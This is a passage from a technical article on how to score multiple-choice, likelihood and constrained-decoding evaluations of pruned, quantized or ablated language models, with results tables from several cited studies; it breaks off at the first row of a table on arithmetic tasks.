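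Lesion studies have reason to use both letter scoring and full-answer scoring. A fall under both is better evidence that the model has lost the knowledge than a fall under letter scoring alone, which may come from damage to the link between options and labels. Within one comparison, however, all candidates should be of the same kind. When *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) measures which of two answers a model prefers, it compares letters only with letters and full answers only with full answers, and puts "Final answer:" before both.

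### Length normalisation and the better of two scores

Continuation scoring can use either the summed log-probability of an answer or that sum divided by the answer's length. The two scores gave significantly different results in 6 of the 64 comparisons by Abbas and colleagues, all 6 of them on HaluEval. They also tried subtracting the log-probability that each answer text has without the question, which corrects for texts that score well because they are common English. In a lesion study, both log-probabilities must come from the lesioned model, since the lesion may also change how probable a text is without the question.

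EleutherAI's evaluation program reports both raw accuracy (from the sums) and length-normalised accuracy for many tests, so researchers may be tempted to report whichever is higher. Liu, Saxena and colleagues (2026) did this in the main results of *GPrune-LLM*, which presents a method for choosing which neurons and attention heads to remove. For five of their seven tests, they took the higher of the two accuracies separately for each model. They acknowledge that this can compare one model's raw accuracy with another's length-normalised accuracy. As a check, they recalculated all the results from the same outputs, using length-normalised accuracy wherever it was available.

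The table shows the effect on ARC-Easy for Llama-2-7B, intact and with about half of its parameters removed. Wanda-sp and FLAP are older methods for choosing which parameters to remove, and the last row applies GPrune-LLM on top of FLAP.

| Model | Higher of the two (%) | Length-normalised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 69.36 | 53.58 |
| Wanda-sp | 29.00 | 29.00 |
| FLAP | 35.52 | 34.09 |
| GPrune-LLM with FLAP | 44.57 | 38.80 |

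The intact model appears to lose 15.8 points just because the metric changes. Its fall after Wanda-sp pruning is 40.4 points in the first column and 24.6 in the second. The Wanda-sp figure is the same in both columns, so the pruned model's length-normalised accuracy was at least as high as its raw accuracy, while the intact model's raw accuracy was higher than its length-normalised accuracy. The first column therefore mixes raw and length-normalised scores. GPrune-LLM's advantage over FLAP also shrinks from 9.1 points in the first column to 4.7 in the second.

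Length-normalised accuracy doesn't necessarily measure a model's ability better than raw accuracy. Scoring both models by raw accuracy would have given a fall of at least 40.4 points. Correcting for guessing brings the two metrics closer together. With chance at 25%, the Wanda-sp model kept 14% of the intact model's above-chance score under length normalisation and at most 9% under raw scoring, so it had lost most of its measured ability by either metric.

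Taking the higher of the two scores also inflates the accuracy of models that are guessing. After FLAP removed 70% of Llama-2-13B, the model's accuracy on PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physical knowledge, was 53.23% using the higher score and 50.05% using the length-normalised score.

The recalculation did not change the main conclusion of Liu and colleagues. GPrune-LLM still had the best average in all nine combinations of model and pruning level. One comparison reversed: with 60% of Llama-2-13B removed, GPrune-LLM with FLAP originally led FLAP alone by 44.06 to 43.49, but trailed it by 43.56 to 43.87 after the recalculation. The reversal is probably due to an error in the tables. FLAP's PIQA score rose from 52.98 to 58.11 in the recalculation, which is impossible if the original figure was the higher of the two scores. If 58.11 is correct, FLAP alone was ahead in the original averages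 too.

Researchers can avoid these problems by choosing one metric per test in advance and using it for the intact model, the lesioned models and the random-lesion controls.

### Which tokens to read, and where

A label can have several spellings. The model may assign some probability to "A" and some to " A" with a leading space, which are usually different tokens. Pasa and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the spellings in a set $S$:

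$$\ell(S \mid x) = \log \sum_{s \in S} p(s \mid x)$$

*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that for three Qwen3 models, the versions with and without a space picked the same letter on 96% to 98% of passages. The other 2% to 4% could matter if a lesion lowers accuracy by only a few points. Pooling the versions can also count text that isn't an answer, because "A" may be the first word of a sentence. Guo and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct sometimes began its reply with a phrase like "A clever question!", which they didn't count as an answer letter.

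The program reads these probabilities at a single place, usually just after "Answer:" or at the start of the model's reply. It returns a score even if the model is about to write something else there. Guo and colleagues studied this problem in intact models. In their main test, a model wrote a short note about a passage and then answered a multiple-choice question using only the note. In a separate prompt, it had to forecast how many of 100 such readers would answer correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. That prompt quoted the whole question, including its instruction to answer with A, B, C or D.

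The models often answered the quoted question first. In one example, Qwen3-4B gave the letter A a probability of almost 1 and the five permitted numbers a combined probability of about 5 in a trillion. It then wrote "A", followed by its forecast of 50. A scorer that divides each number's probability by the total for all five would have turned these tiny values into an ordinary-looking forecast.

To test whether such forecasts were better than guessing, Guo and colleagues calculated the AUC, which is the probability that a forecast is higher for a question the reader got right than for one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. Over 240 passages, the average AUC for the three Qwen3 models was 0.4929 (95% interval 0.4390 to 0.5458). They then started the model's reply with an answer stem, "Out of 100 such readers, about", and read the probabilities after it. The average rose to 0.6152, an increase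 of 0.1223 (interval 0.0449 to 0.1993). For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the AUC rose from 0.5231 to 0.6044.

The stem made the forecasts informative, but they still scored slightly worse than always forecasting 50%. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome (lower is better), was 0.2544 for Qwen3 and 0.2522 for Llama, compared with 0.2500 for the constant forecast.

The instruction inside the quoted question caused the Qwen3 failures, since deleting it stopped the models from starting with a letter. Mistral-7B and Falcon-7B often had a different problem. Their prompt templates left out the final space, so the most likely next token was often the space itself. Adding the space to every candidate doesn't always help. In another test, it raised the candidates' total probability in Qwen3-4B from about 0.00001 to 0.994, but the program scored only each candidate's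 first token, which was now the same space, so every candidate got the same score.

A lesion could create this kind of mismatch in a prompt that worked for the intact model, for example by making a line break more likely than a letter after "Answer:". The experimenter should therefore check the most probable next token in both models, and let both generate text freely from that point for a few dozen questions. If a stem is necessary, both models should get the same one.

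### What to record beside accuracy

Option mass, as Guo and colleagues define it, is the total probability of the candidates' first tokens at the place where the program reads:

$$\mu(c) = \sum_{t \in F} p(t \mid c)$$

Here $c$ is the text up to that place and $F$ is the set of different first tokens. In the egg example from the first section, the probabilities of the four letters add up to an option mass of 0.78. If a lesion divided all four probabilities by a million, accuracy would stay the same, and only the option mass would show that the model was no longer likely to write a letter.

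Guo and colleagues treat a median below 0.5 as a warning. For all nine models they tested with the forecasting prompt, the median was below 0.5 without the stem and above it with the stem. The threshold suits letters and numbers better than full answer texts, because a correct answer usually has many possible wordings and even an intact model may give the listed wordings little probability. For continuation scoring, comparing the lesioned model's option mass with the intact model's makes more sense.

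A score can be useful even when option mass is low. Guo and colleagues also tested lm-polygraph, a program that estimates a model's confidence from the probability of the word "True". On general-knowledge questions, "True" and "False" together had a median probability of at most 0.00000005 in the Qwen3 models. The program's score had an AUC of 0.473 for telling correct answers from incorrect ones, but comparing "True" with "False" at the same position raised the AUC to 0.860. With an answer stem, it was only slightly higher, at 0.868. Damaged models may likewise rank options well even if they would never write them.

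The margin is the log-probability of the right option minus that of the best wrong one. In the egg example it is log(0.27/0.34), or −0.23, under letter scoring, and −1.71 + 2.00, or 0.29, under continuation scoring. The margin can reveal damage before any answer changes. If a lesion reduces the margin on a question from 3 to 0.5, the model still answers correctly, but a slightly larger lesion might change the answer.

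Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, presented at ICML, use the average margin over $N$ questions:

$$\mathrm{DM} = \frac{(r_1 - w_1) + \cdots + (r_N - w_N)}{N}$$

where $r_i$ is the raw score of the correct option for question $i$ and $w_i$ is the highest raw score among the wrong options. They calculated it after each layer, by applying the model's final scoring step to the intermediate vectors. In Llama3-8B, the average margin on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, was negative in the early layers and turned positive at about layer 18. They call the layers before this point the silent phase and the layers after it the decisive phase.

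They then removed layers near the boundary. The table gives accuracy without layer 17, just before the boundary, and without layer 19, just after it.

| Test | Options | Without layer 17 (%) | Without layer 19 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 72.3 | 82.7 |
| HellaSwag (how a scene continues) | 4 | 47.4 | 71.9 |
| MMLU | 4 | 57.0 | 64.7 |
| PIQA | 2 | 80.6 | 79.9 |
| BoolQ | 2 | 81.2 | 81.0 |
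| WinoGrande | 2 | 58.1 | 58.1 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that layers just before the boundary are a bottleneck for forming decisions. A narrower explanation fits the table at least as well: layer 17 may mainly help the model distinguish four labelled options. Removing layer 17 did more harm than removing layer 19 only on the tests with four options, and their formula uses one token score per option, which implies letter scoring. Continuation scoring of the same lesions would test this explanation.

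The scoring method seems to matter for one of their other models. They describe the intact Llama2-7B's accuracy on HellaSwag as extremely low, and its average margin is negative at every layer. Liu and colleagues measured 73% accuracy for the same intact model on the same test, using length-normalised answer texts.

A model can also choose correctly when its average margin is negative. Removing layers 17 and 18 together pushed the average below zero on ARC-Challenge, but accuracy was 55%, more than twice the chance level. One reason is that the margin compares the right option with the highest-scoring of three wrong ones. If the four scores were drawn independently from the same normal distribution, the average margin would be about −0.85 standard deviations. The average can also hide large differences between questions, so the whole distribution of margins is worth plotting.

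Letter frequency, which Shi and colleagues call option frequency, is the share of questions on which the model chooses each letter. When they removed half of the layers, the models chose one letter for most questions. Accuracy then mostly reflects how often that letter is correct. On a balanced four-option test it would be about 25%, the same as random guessing, but the two cases need different follow-up tests. Rotating the options can reveal whether a model with a strong letter preference still gives each letter a higher score when it is correct than when it is wrong.

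Yes/no tests need the same check. When Abbas and colleagues quantized Llama-3.2-1B to 4 bits, its share of "Yes" answers on BoolQ fell from 48% to 38%. In SmolLM2-135M the share fell from 58% to 19%, although "Yes" was the correct answer to 62% of the questions. The smaller model could barely distinguish the two kinds of question before or after quantization, so the drop came from a stronger bias toward answering "No" rather than a loss of knowledge.

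Experimenters should also keep the individual answers, because gains and losses can cancel out in the overall accuracy. SmolLM2-135M's accuracy on HaluEval fell by only 1.3 points after quantization, but 9.2% of its answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Some changes may come from the software. With LLM.int8(), a common way of running models at 8-bit precision, Abbas and colleagues found that changing which questions the computer processed together altered between 0.8% and 6.4% of the answers. At 16-bit precision, it altered at most 0.6%. An experimenter looking for a small lesion effect should therefore avoid this 8-bit method, or at least measure the variation it causes.

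### Scoring the answer after a chain of thought

Likelihood scoring can also measure how much a lesion raises a model's loss, which is the negative log-probability of a correct text, averaged over its tokens. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) shows why measuring the loss on only the final answer of a worked solution is a bad choice. He tested two models with 1.5 billion parameters and two with 7 billion on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One model of each size was an ordinary Qwen2.5 model, and the other had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

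With the chain of thought in the prompt, the loss on the final-answer tokens was between 0.00009 and 0.0036, which corresponds to a probability of at least 99.6% per token. Without the chain, the loss was 1.24 to 1.65 higher. The chain already stated the answer, so the model only had to copy it. A lesion that destroyed the model's arithmetic but left copying intact would therefore hardly change the score with the chain in the prompt.

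Mishra then tested whether this affects decisions about which parts matter. He applied mean ablation to each attention head in turn and ranked the heads by how much the loss rose, once on the final-answer tokens and once on the reasoning tokens. He then removed the lowest-ranked heads and had the models write out solutions to more than 500 new problems. The table gives the accuracy lost by ranking heads on the answer tokens instead of the reasoning tokens.

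| Model | Heads removed | Repeats | Accuracy lost (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 40 of 336 | 5 | 27.6 | 18.8 to 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 44 of 336 | 5 | 32.2 | 26.4 to 38.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 118 of 784 | 3 | −1.1 | −18.6 to 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 118 of 784 | 3 | 20.5 | −7.4 to 38.4 |

The effect is clear for the two small models. The intervals for the 7-billion-parameter models are too wide to show whether there is an effect, and Mishra treats the DeepSeek result as unresolved.

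Part of the drop in accuracy came from malformed output. With the answer-token ranking, only 56% to 64% of outputs had the expected format, compared with more than 97% with the reasoning-token ranking. But accuracy was close to zero, so most of the correctly formatted answers must have been wrong too.

The near-zero loss can't be the whole explanation, either. Mishra also ranked heads by the loss on the final answer without the chain, where the model can't copy and the loss is much higher. This ranking did just as badly, with drops of 27.6 points in the small DeepSeek model and 35.9 in the small Qwen model. The heads that help a model answer in one step seem to differ from those it needs to write out a solution.

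Scoring the reasoning tokens worked better for choosing heads, but their average loss isn't a substitute for accuracy. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the answer-token ranking led to a loss on reasoning tokens 0.35 lower than the reasoning-token ranking did, which looks better, but accuracy was 20.5 points lower. This is the only model where the two measures disagreed, and its accuracy gap might be due to chance ($p = 0.07$). In the small DeepSeek model, the answer-token ranking did worse on both measures. Its loss was 3.18 higher, which multiplies perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by about 24, so Mishra's summary that perplexity "barely moves" doesn't fit this model.

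Small lesions may be impossible to rank by loss. When Mishra disabled single feed-forward neurons in the small DeepSeek model, the median change in loss was 0.000024, below the 0.0001 that rounding errors could produce. Importance scores from two halves of the data had a rank correlation of 0.06 for single neurons but 0.78 for groups of 100.

### Claims that likelihood scores can support

Likelihood scores can support claims about what a model can do in one step, such as recall a fact or prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. If a lesioned model still scores well above chance when the answer options are rotated, the relevant information reaches its output, even if the model can't write a sentence. Researchers also need to score the options without the question, because some wrong answers are implausible by themselves.

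However, choosing from a list is easier than recalling an answer. Wen and colleagues found that a damaged model wrote better answers when shown a list of options that included the right one, but not when shown only three wrong options. A high multiple-choice score therefore shows that the model can recognise the answer. Continuation scoring without a list tests recall better, though it still supplies the answer's wording.

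A drop in score is weaker evidence that the model lost knowledge than a stable score is that it kept it, because the lesion may have changed the model's preference for certain letters or its ability to match options to their labels. Loss of knowledge is a more convincing explanation if the score drops under both letter and continuation scoring, the total probability on the option letters stays high under letter scoring, and random lesions of the same size lower the score less.

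Likelihood scores can't show that a model can carry out a multi-step solution. In the egg problem, a model that ranks 19 above 15, 24 and 29 may have estimated the answer or ruled out the others. If the prompt contains the working, the model may only be copying from it. Teacher forcing can test a single step, such as whether the model ranks 19 highest after "24 − 5 =". But the supplied text already includes the choice to multiply first, the 24 carried forward and the choice to subtract. To test whether the lesioned model can do those things itself, the experimenter has to have it generate the full solution.

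## Using constrained decoding on a damaged model

Under constrained decoding, the model writes its answer instead of choosing from a list, but loses no credit for a missing phrase or a stray bracket. This seems well suited to a model that can no longer follow a format, but literature searches in October 2026 found no lesion study that scored answers this way. Among recent studies that disable attention heads, *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) measures differences between raw token scores, and *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) extracts numbers from freely written GSM8K answers. The evidence on constraints comes from intact models, so applying it to lesioned ones is an inference.

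### How the constraint works

Before each token, a parser compares the text so far with a grammar (a formal description of the permitted outputs) or a list, and returns the tokens that may come next. The program sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. If $p_t(v)$ is the model's probability for token $v$ at step $t$ and $A_t$ is the set of legal tokens, the new probability is

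$$q_t(v) = \begin{cases} p_t(v)/Z_t & \text{if } v \in A_t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad Z_t = \sum_{v \in A_t} p_t(v)$$

The program then picks the next token using $q_t$. According to *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023), the method works with greedy decoding, sampling and other ways of picking tokens, but needs access to the probability of every token in the vocabulary.

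With constrained decoding, a finished answer always has the right form, but *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that the method doesn't guarantee that the model will finish or that the content will be correct. For example, a digits-only grammar would have allowed the long string of zeros that one of Dura and colleagues' damaged models wrote. Limiting the number of digits prevents this.

### How a constraint can change the answer

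Suppose the answer to the egg question must be exactly three tokens: a number, the word "eggs" and the end-of-text token. The table gives invented probabilities for the two numbers the model might write first.

| Token | Answer starting with 24 | Answer starting with 19 |
|---|---|---|
| The number | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| "eggs" | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| End of text | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| All three | 0.012 | 0.243 |

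The most probable first token is 24 because it begins the calculation "24 − 5 = 19". Without a constraint, greedy decoding writes out the calculation and reaches the right answer. With the constraint, 24 is still the most probable legal first token, but the minus sign is illegal, so the answer has to continue as "24 eggs". Constrained sampling produces this wrong answer 0.60/0.90, or 67%, of the time, even though the model assigns "19 eggs" about 20 times the probability of "24 eggs" as a complete answer.

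*AdapTrack* (2025) shows how a constraint changes the odds between any two legal answers, here called $a$ and $b$:

$$\frac{P_{\text{con}}(a)}{P_{\text{con}}(b)} = \frac{\prod_t Z_t(b)}{\prod_t Z_t(a)} \times \frac{P(a)}{P(b)}$$

Here $P$ is the model's own probability, $P_{\text{con}}$ is the probability under the constraint, and the products run over the steps of each answer. For "24 eggs" the legal shares multiply to 0.90 × 0.04 × 0.50 = 0.018, and for "19 eggs" to 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.729. The constraint therefore multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 40.5. A lesion could turn a right answer into a wrong one without impairing the model's arithmetic, just by making the model more likely to start with its working.

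The exact correction weights each legal token by the probability that the model would then complete a legal answer. In the example this probability is 0.02 after 24 and 0.81 after 19, which gives 19 a corrected probability of 95%. Computing these weights for long outputs is impractical. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, estimate them with a small model trained on 1,000 free outputs for each grammar. An experimenter would have to retrain the small model for every lesion, and a badly damaged language model might write too few legal outputs for it to learn from.

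When there are few legal answers, it is simpler to compute the full probability of each one, which is continuation scoring with plain sums. When each answer is a single token, such as an option letter, constrained decoding causes no distortion, and greedy constrained decoding gives the same result as letter scoring.

Another option is beam search, which keeps several partial answers and extends them all. *GrammarRL* (2026) reports that it can recover from a poor start but uses about three times the compute. In the egg example, it helps only if the program ranks the answers by the model's original probabilities. If the program uses the rescaled probabilities, "24 eggs" still ranks first, by 0.67 to 0.33.

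Some evidence suggests that damaged models can produce correct answers on paths that greedy decoding doesn't take. Greedy decoding failed on 560 items for the pruned model tested by Wen and colleagues. At least one of five beam-search paths contained the correct answer on 20.2% of those items, roughly twice the rate for the intact model's failures. These figures are upper limits, because a scorer wouldn't know which of the five paths to choose.

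### Where to apply the constraint

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) compares three placements of the format constraint, each of which relieves the tested model of different demands. In the first, the model writes everything, including its working, inside a JSON object with a "reason" field and an "answer" field. In the second, it reasons freely until it tries to stop or reaches a length limit, and the program then constrains only the final answer. In the third, it writes freely and a second model, Qwen3-32B, converts the result to the required format.

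| Placement | Demands removed | Demands left or added |
|---|---|---|
| Whole output | Remembering the format | Coherent working, written inside the format; ending the working in time |
| Final answer only | Format, final-answer phrase, knowing when to stop | Coherent working; carrying the result into the answer |
| Conversion by a second model | All formatting by the tested model | Coherent working that contains the answer; the second model may solve the problem itself |

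None of these placements prevents loops in the working. In the whole-output version, a looping model may never reach the answer field. Even some intact models had failures in this version. On a task with eight words, 6.2% of Qwen3.5-27B's constrained JSON outputs didn't parse, probably because the model ran out of tokens before closing the object. With only the final answer constrained, the share was 0.1%.

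For a lesion study, it is usually best to constrain only the final answer. The lesioned model can then write its working as it normally would, and it still has to give the answer itself. Because this forces an answer, the precautions for forced answers apply, including cutting loops before the constraint starts. If the experimenter uses a second model instead, it should be the same intact model for every lesion.

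### Format constraints and validity constraints

Nguyen and colleagues also distinguish format constraints from validity constraints. A format constraint requires the JSON structure but accepts any text as the answer. A validity constraint also limits the answer to what the experimenter knows is possible, such as whole numbers. In their LastLetter task, the model joins the last letters of four words, so the validity constraint requires exactly four letters. The table shows accuracy for five of the ten models they tested on this task, all of them intact.

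| Model | JSON, free (%) | JSON, format (%) | JSON, format and validity (%) | Final answer, free (%) | Final answer, format (%) | Final answer, format and validity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 53.6 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.0 | 35.8 | 43.8 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6 | 75.6 | 79.6 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 60.9 | 61.6 | 69.1 | 50.1 | 63.0 | 75.5 |
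| Qwen3.5-9B | 23.1 | 86.7 | 88.9 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 92.8 |

The format constraint helped when a model often broke the format and had almost no effect otherwise. Its largest effect was on Qwen3.5-9B, whose score rose from 23.1% to 86.7% when it wrote everything as JSON. The parser rejected even correct JSON if it was inside a Markdown code fence, so a more lenient parser would also have produced some of these gains.

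Constraining the whole output can lower accuracy even in an intact model. On the eight-word version of the task, all of Llama3-8B's constrained JSON outputs parsed, but only 1.8% were correct. It scored 15.5% when it reasoned freely and the format constraint applied only to the final answer. The intact model did poorly because it reasoned badly inside JSON, but in a lesion study, a readable-answer rate of 100% with accuracy near zero would look like a lost ability.

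Validity constraints gave more consistent gains, up to 17.4 points for Llama3-8B. Some only changed the answer's formatting, by removing spaces between letters or, on GSM8K, turning 28.00 into 28. Others supplied information, as when the model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, then answered "oya", and the four-letter rule made it write "oyaa" instead. Such a rule might hide damage to the model's ability to track how many letters it has written. A lesion study should therefore start with the format constraint alone and report any gain from a validity constraint separately.

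Nguyen and colleagues also prove that a constraint can't reduce accuracy if the prompt, the reasoning and the expected format stay the same. If $Y^*$ is the correct answer in the required form, then

$$P_{\text{con}}(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t(Y^*)} \ge P(Y^*)$$

because none of the legal shares exceeds one. But the proof counts an answer as correct only in exactly that form. In the egg example, the constraint does raise the probability of "19 eggs", from 0.243 to 0.333. It also rules out "24 − 5 = 19", which the model was more likely to write and a lenient scorer would have accepted.

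### When the grammar is incomplete

A grammar that forbids some correct answers can do much more harm. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) had intact models write TypeScript programs under a constraint that checks both grammar and data types but doesn't support some common features, such as calling a function before defining it. Across six models, programs written without the constraint passed the tests more often in nearly every comparison. On HumanEval, at the lowest sampling temperature, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82.3% of the problems without the constraint and 72.3% with it.

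In one problem, Gemma-2-2B's unconstrained solution called a function named isPalindrome and defined it further down. The constraint blocked that name after the letters "is", so the model completed it as isNaN, a built-in function that does something else, and the program was legal but wrong. In other cases, the same substitution made the model loop until it ran out of time or tokens.

Biagiola and colleagues then isolated the effect with TOML, a simple format for configuration files. They compared a complete grammar with an otherwise identical one that forbade a space before the equals sign. The table shows how often the output exactly matched the reference file.

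| Model | No constraint (%) | Complete grammar (%) | No space before "=" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 31.3 | 48.1 | 28.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 40.3 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B | 62.5 | 62.5 | 1.9 |

Forbidding one optional space almost eliminated the largest model's correct answers, and 97% of its runs hit the time or token limit. Gemma-2-2B hit the token limit in 62.5% of runs, compared with 8.9% under the complete grammar. Forbidding comments had hardly any effect because the models could easily answer without them.

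These failures resemble lesion damage, but the models were undamaged. Testing the intact model under the same constraint would reveal a grammar like the one that forbids the space, but not a mismatch that appears only after the lesion, such as the damaged model writing "19.0" where the intact model wrote "19". The survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) describes a constraint as minimally invasive if it leaves every valid output possible. The experimenter can test for this by checking whether the grammar accepts correct answers that the intact and damaged models gave without the constraint. When Biagiola and colleagues ran this kind of check for Gemma-2-2B, the constraint rejected 982 of 4,231 programs that the TypeScript compiler had accepted.

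### Guesses in the required format

Even with a complete grammar, constrained decoding can replace an answer that can't be parsed with one that is valid but wrong. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) reports that when small models had to give only an answer in a fixed JSON format, the share of valid outputs rose from 61.5% to 100%, while the share that was valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. By subtraction, the share that was both valid and correct went from 12.0% to 11.1%.

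In Ma, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct but Unselectable*, the constraint did raise final accuracy. Their system generates several candidate answers to each question with Qwen3-1.7B, keeps up to eight, and has a separate selector model choose one. They report three quantities:

- $O$ is the share of questions for which at least one candidate gives the correct letter.
- $V|O$ is the share of those questions on which the selector chooses a correct candidate.
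- $F$ is the final accuracy, equal to $O \times V|O$.

A readable but wrong letter doesn't count towards $O$, so $O$ differs from the rate of readable answers. The free and constrained versions used the same sampled text until the constraint began. The table gives results for 512 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, and for the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, which have four each.

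| Test | Decoding | $O$ (%) | $V\|O$ (%) | $F$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Free | 31.5 | 72.1 | 22.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | Constrained | 62.3 | 48.6 | 30.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Free | 20.7 | 82.9 | 17.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | Constrained | 75.3 | 39.6 | 29.8 |

On MMLU-Pro, the constraint added a correct candidate for a net 158 questions, but the final answer was correct on only 39 more. $V|O$ now includes many questions on which the correct letter may have been one stray guess among several, so its fall doesn't mean that the selector got worse. Eight independent random guesses among ten letters would include the correct one 57% of the time, not far below the measured 62.3%. The final accuracy of 30.3% is still about three times what guessing would give, so the model's answers contained real information.

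The GPQA result is less convincing. Accuracy rose by 12.6 points, but guessing among four options would score 25% on average. Without the constraint, the model scored below 25% because unreadable answers were marked wrong. The constrained score corresponds to 59 correct answers out of 198, and random guessing would do at least that well about 7% of the time. Most of the apparent recovery could therefore come from guesses that the constraint made readable.

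A lesioned model that often writes unreadable answers could show the same kind of recovery. The accuracy of the answers that become readable helps to tell guessing from retained ability. As before, let $r$ be the readable-answer rate and $q$ the accuracy among readable answers, both measured without a constraint. If the constraint leaves these answers unchanged and gives an overall accuracy of $A_{\text{con}}$, the accuracy of the newly readable answers is

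$$h = \frac{A_{\text{con}} - rq}{1-r}$$

Suppose the test has four options and the lesioned model again has $r = 0.60$ and $q = 0.70$, for a score of 42%. If it scores 52% with the constraint, then $h = 0.10/0.40 = 0.25$, which is chance level. If it scores 70%, then $h$ is also 0.70, and the model could still select many of the correct answers that it had failed to express. The experimenter should compare the two sets of outputs question by question, because the formula fails if the constraint also changes answers that were already readable.

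### Checking a constrained score

The chance level depends on the constraint. For option letters, it is usually one divided by the number of options, or the score from always choosing the most common correct letter if that is higher. For numbers, it is harder to calculate because a model may copy a number from the question or always answer with a small one. The experimenter can estimate it by marking the outputs against the answers to different questions, as with a permissive extractor, and can also measure how often copying a number from the question would be correct. A validity constraint that permits only a few values raises the chance level and needs its own estimate.

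The more probability the constraint removes, the more strongly it overrides the model. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls $Z_t$, the total probability of the legal tokens, the feasible mass. For a one-token answer, this is the same kind of quantity as option mass in likelihood scoring. For longer answers, the feasible mass at each step measures distortion. The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,p_t)$ between the constrained probabilities $q_t$ and the original probabilities $p_t$ is $-\log Z_t$, because $q_t(v)/p_t(v) = 1/Z_t$ for every legal token $v$.

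Summing $-\log Z_t$ over all steps gives an answer's total, which is 4.02 for "24 eggs" and 0.32 for "19 eggs", so a high total would have flagged the wrong answer. But *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) warns that such totals describe distortion in theory and don't guarantee what happens in any one greedy run. Recording the lowest $Z_t$ as well shows whether the constraint overrode the model mainly at one step.

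If the feasible mass is low in both the intact and lesioned models, the prompt or grammar probably needs changing. If it is high in the intact model and low in the lesioned one, the lesion has made the required format less likely, and any recovered answers need to be compared with chance. If it is high in both and the lesioned model gives more wrong answers, format probably doesn't explain the drop in accuracy.

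The intact model and the random-lesion controls need the same prompt, grammar, placement and token limits as the lesion of interest. Suppose that in the four-option example, the constraint raises the intact model's score from 80% to 81% and the lesioned model's from 42% to 52%. The gap shrinks from 38 points to 29, but the lesioned model's newly readable answers are right only 25% of the time, the rate expected from guessing, so the smaller gap is no evidence that the lesioned model kept the ability.

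## Testing the skill and the format separately

Changing the scoring method doesn't change what the model has to do to answer the question, so an experimenter can learn more by also changing the task. One new test should require the suspected skill but almost no writing, and another should require the same writing as the original question but not the skill.

### Two matched tasks

Suppose a lesion lowers accuracy on written word problems like the egg question, and the claim is that the missing part does arithmetic. For the skill test, researchers could prompt the model with "What is 9 − 4? Answer:" and score only the next token. The model has to subtract, but it doesn't have to plan steps, keep a long text coherent or write a closing phrase. For the format test, they could give the model a complete worked solution and ask it to rewrite the solution about apples instead of eggs, ending with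 "The answer is 19". The output is as long as an ordinary solution and goes through the same extraction rule, but the model can copy every number from the prompt.

| Skill test | Format test | What the pattern supports |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Holds | The lesion damaged arithmetic |
| Holds | Falls | The lesion damaged writing, and the model can still calculate |
| Falls | Falls | General damage, or separate damage to both |
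| Holds | Holds | Damage to something neither test needs, such as choosing the right operation |

A result from only one of the tests is weak evidence. If accuracy falls on the skill test, the model may have become worse at everything. If accuracy holds on the format test, the model may have failed the written problems because it could no longer understand them, not because it could no longer add.

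A lesion can lower one test's score more than the other's just because the tests differ in difficulty. Suppose a model answers correctly whenever its margin for the right answer is above zero, and margins vary normally with a standard deviation of 1. With an average margin of 2.5 on an easy test and 0.5 on a hard one, it scores 99% and 69%. A lesion that lowers every margin by 1 reduces these scores to 93% and 31%. The hard test loses 38 points and the easy one 6, although the damage was the same. The intact model should therefore have similar accuracy on both tests, and both should also be run on models with random lesions.

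It is even better to find a second lesion that harms performance on the format test but spares the skill test. Neuropsychologists call this pair of results a double dissociation. If one test were just harder, both lesions would harm performance on it more. A double dissociation still doesn't prove that the model has separate parts for the two abilities. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* cites 1993 work by Plaut and Shallice, who produced double dissociations in small networks without separate modules.

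The skill should also be tested in more than one way. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* searched for heads separately on the Cinderella task and the sandwich task. The lesions found on the two tasks usually shared more heads than expected by chance, but only one of 18 produced the intended impairment on both.

### Ready-made arithmetic tasks

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, built a set of short tasks that would suit a lesion study, and scored only the first token of each answer. The table shows the accuracy of two intact models on four of the tasks.

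| Task | Prompt | Answer | Qwen3-8B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate in digits | The answer to 2 * 1 + 3 = is | 5 | 90.8 | 96.0 |
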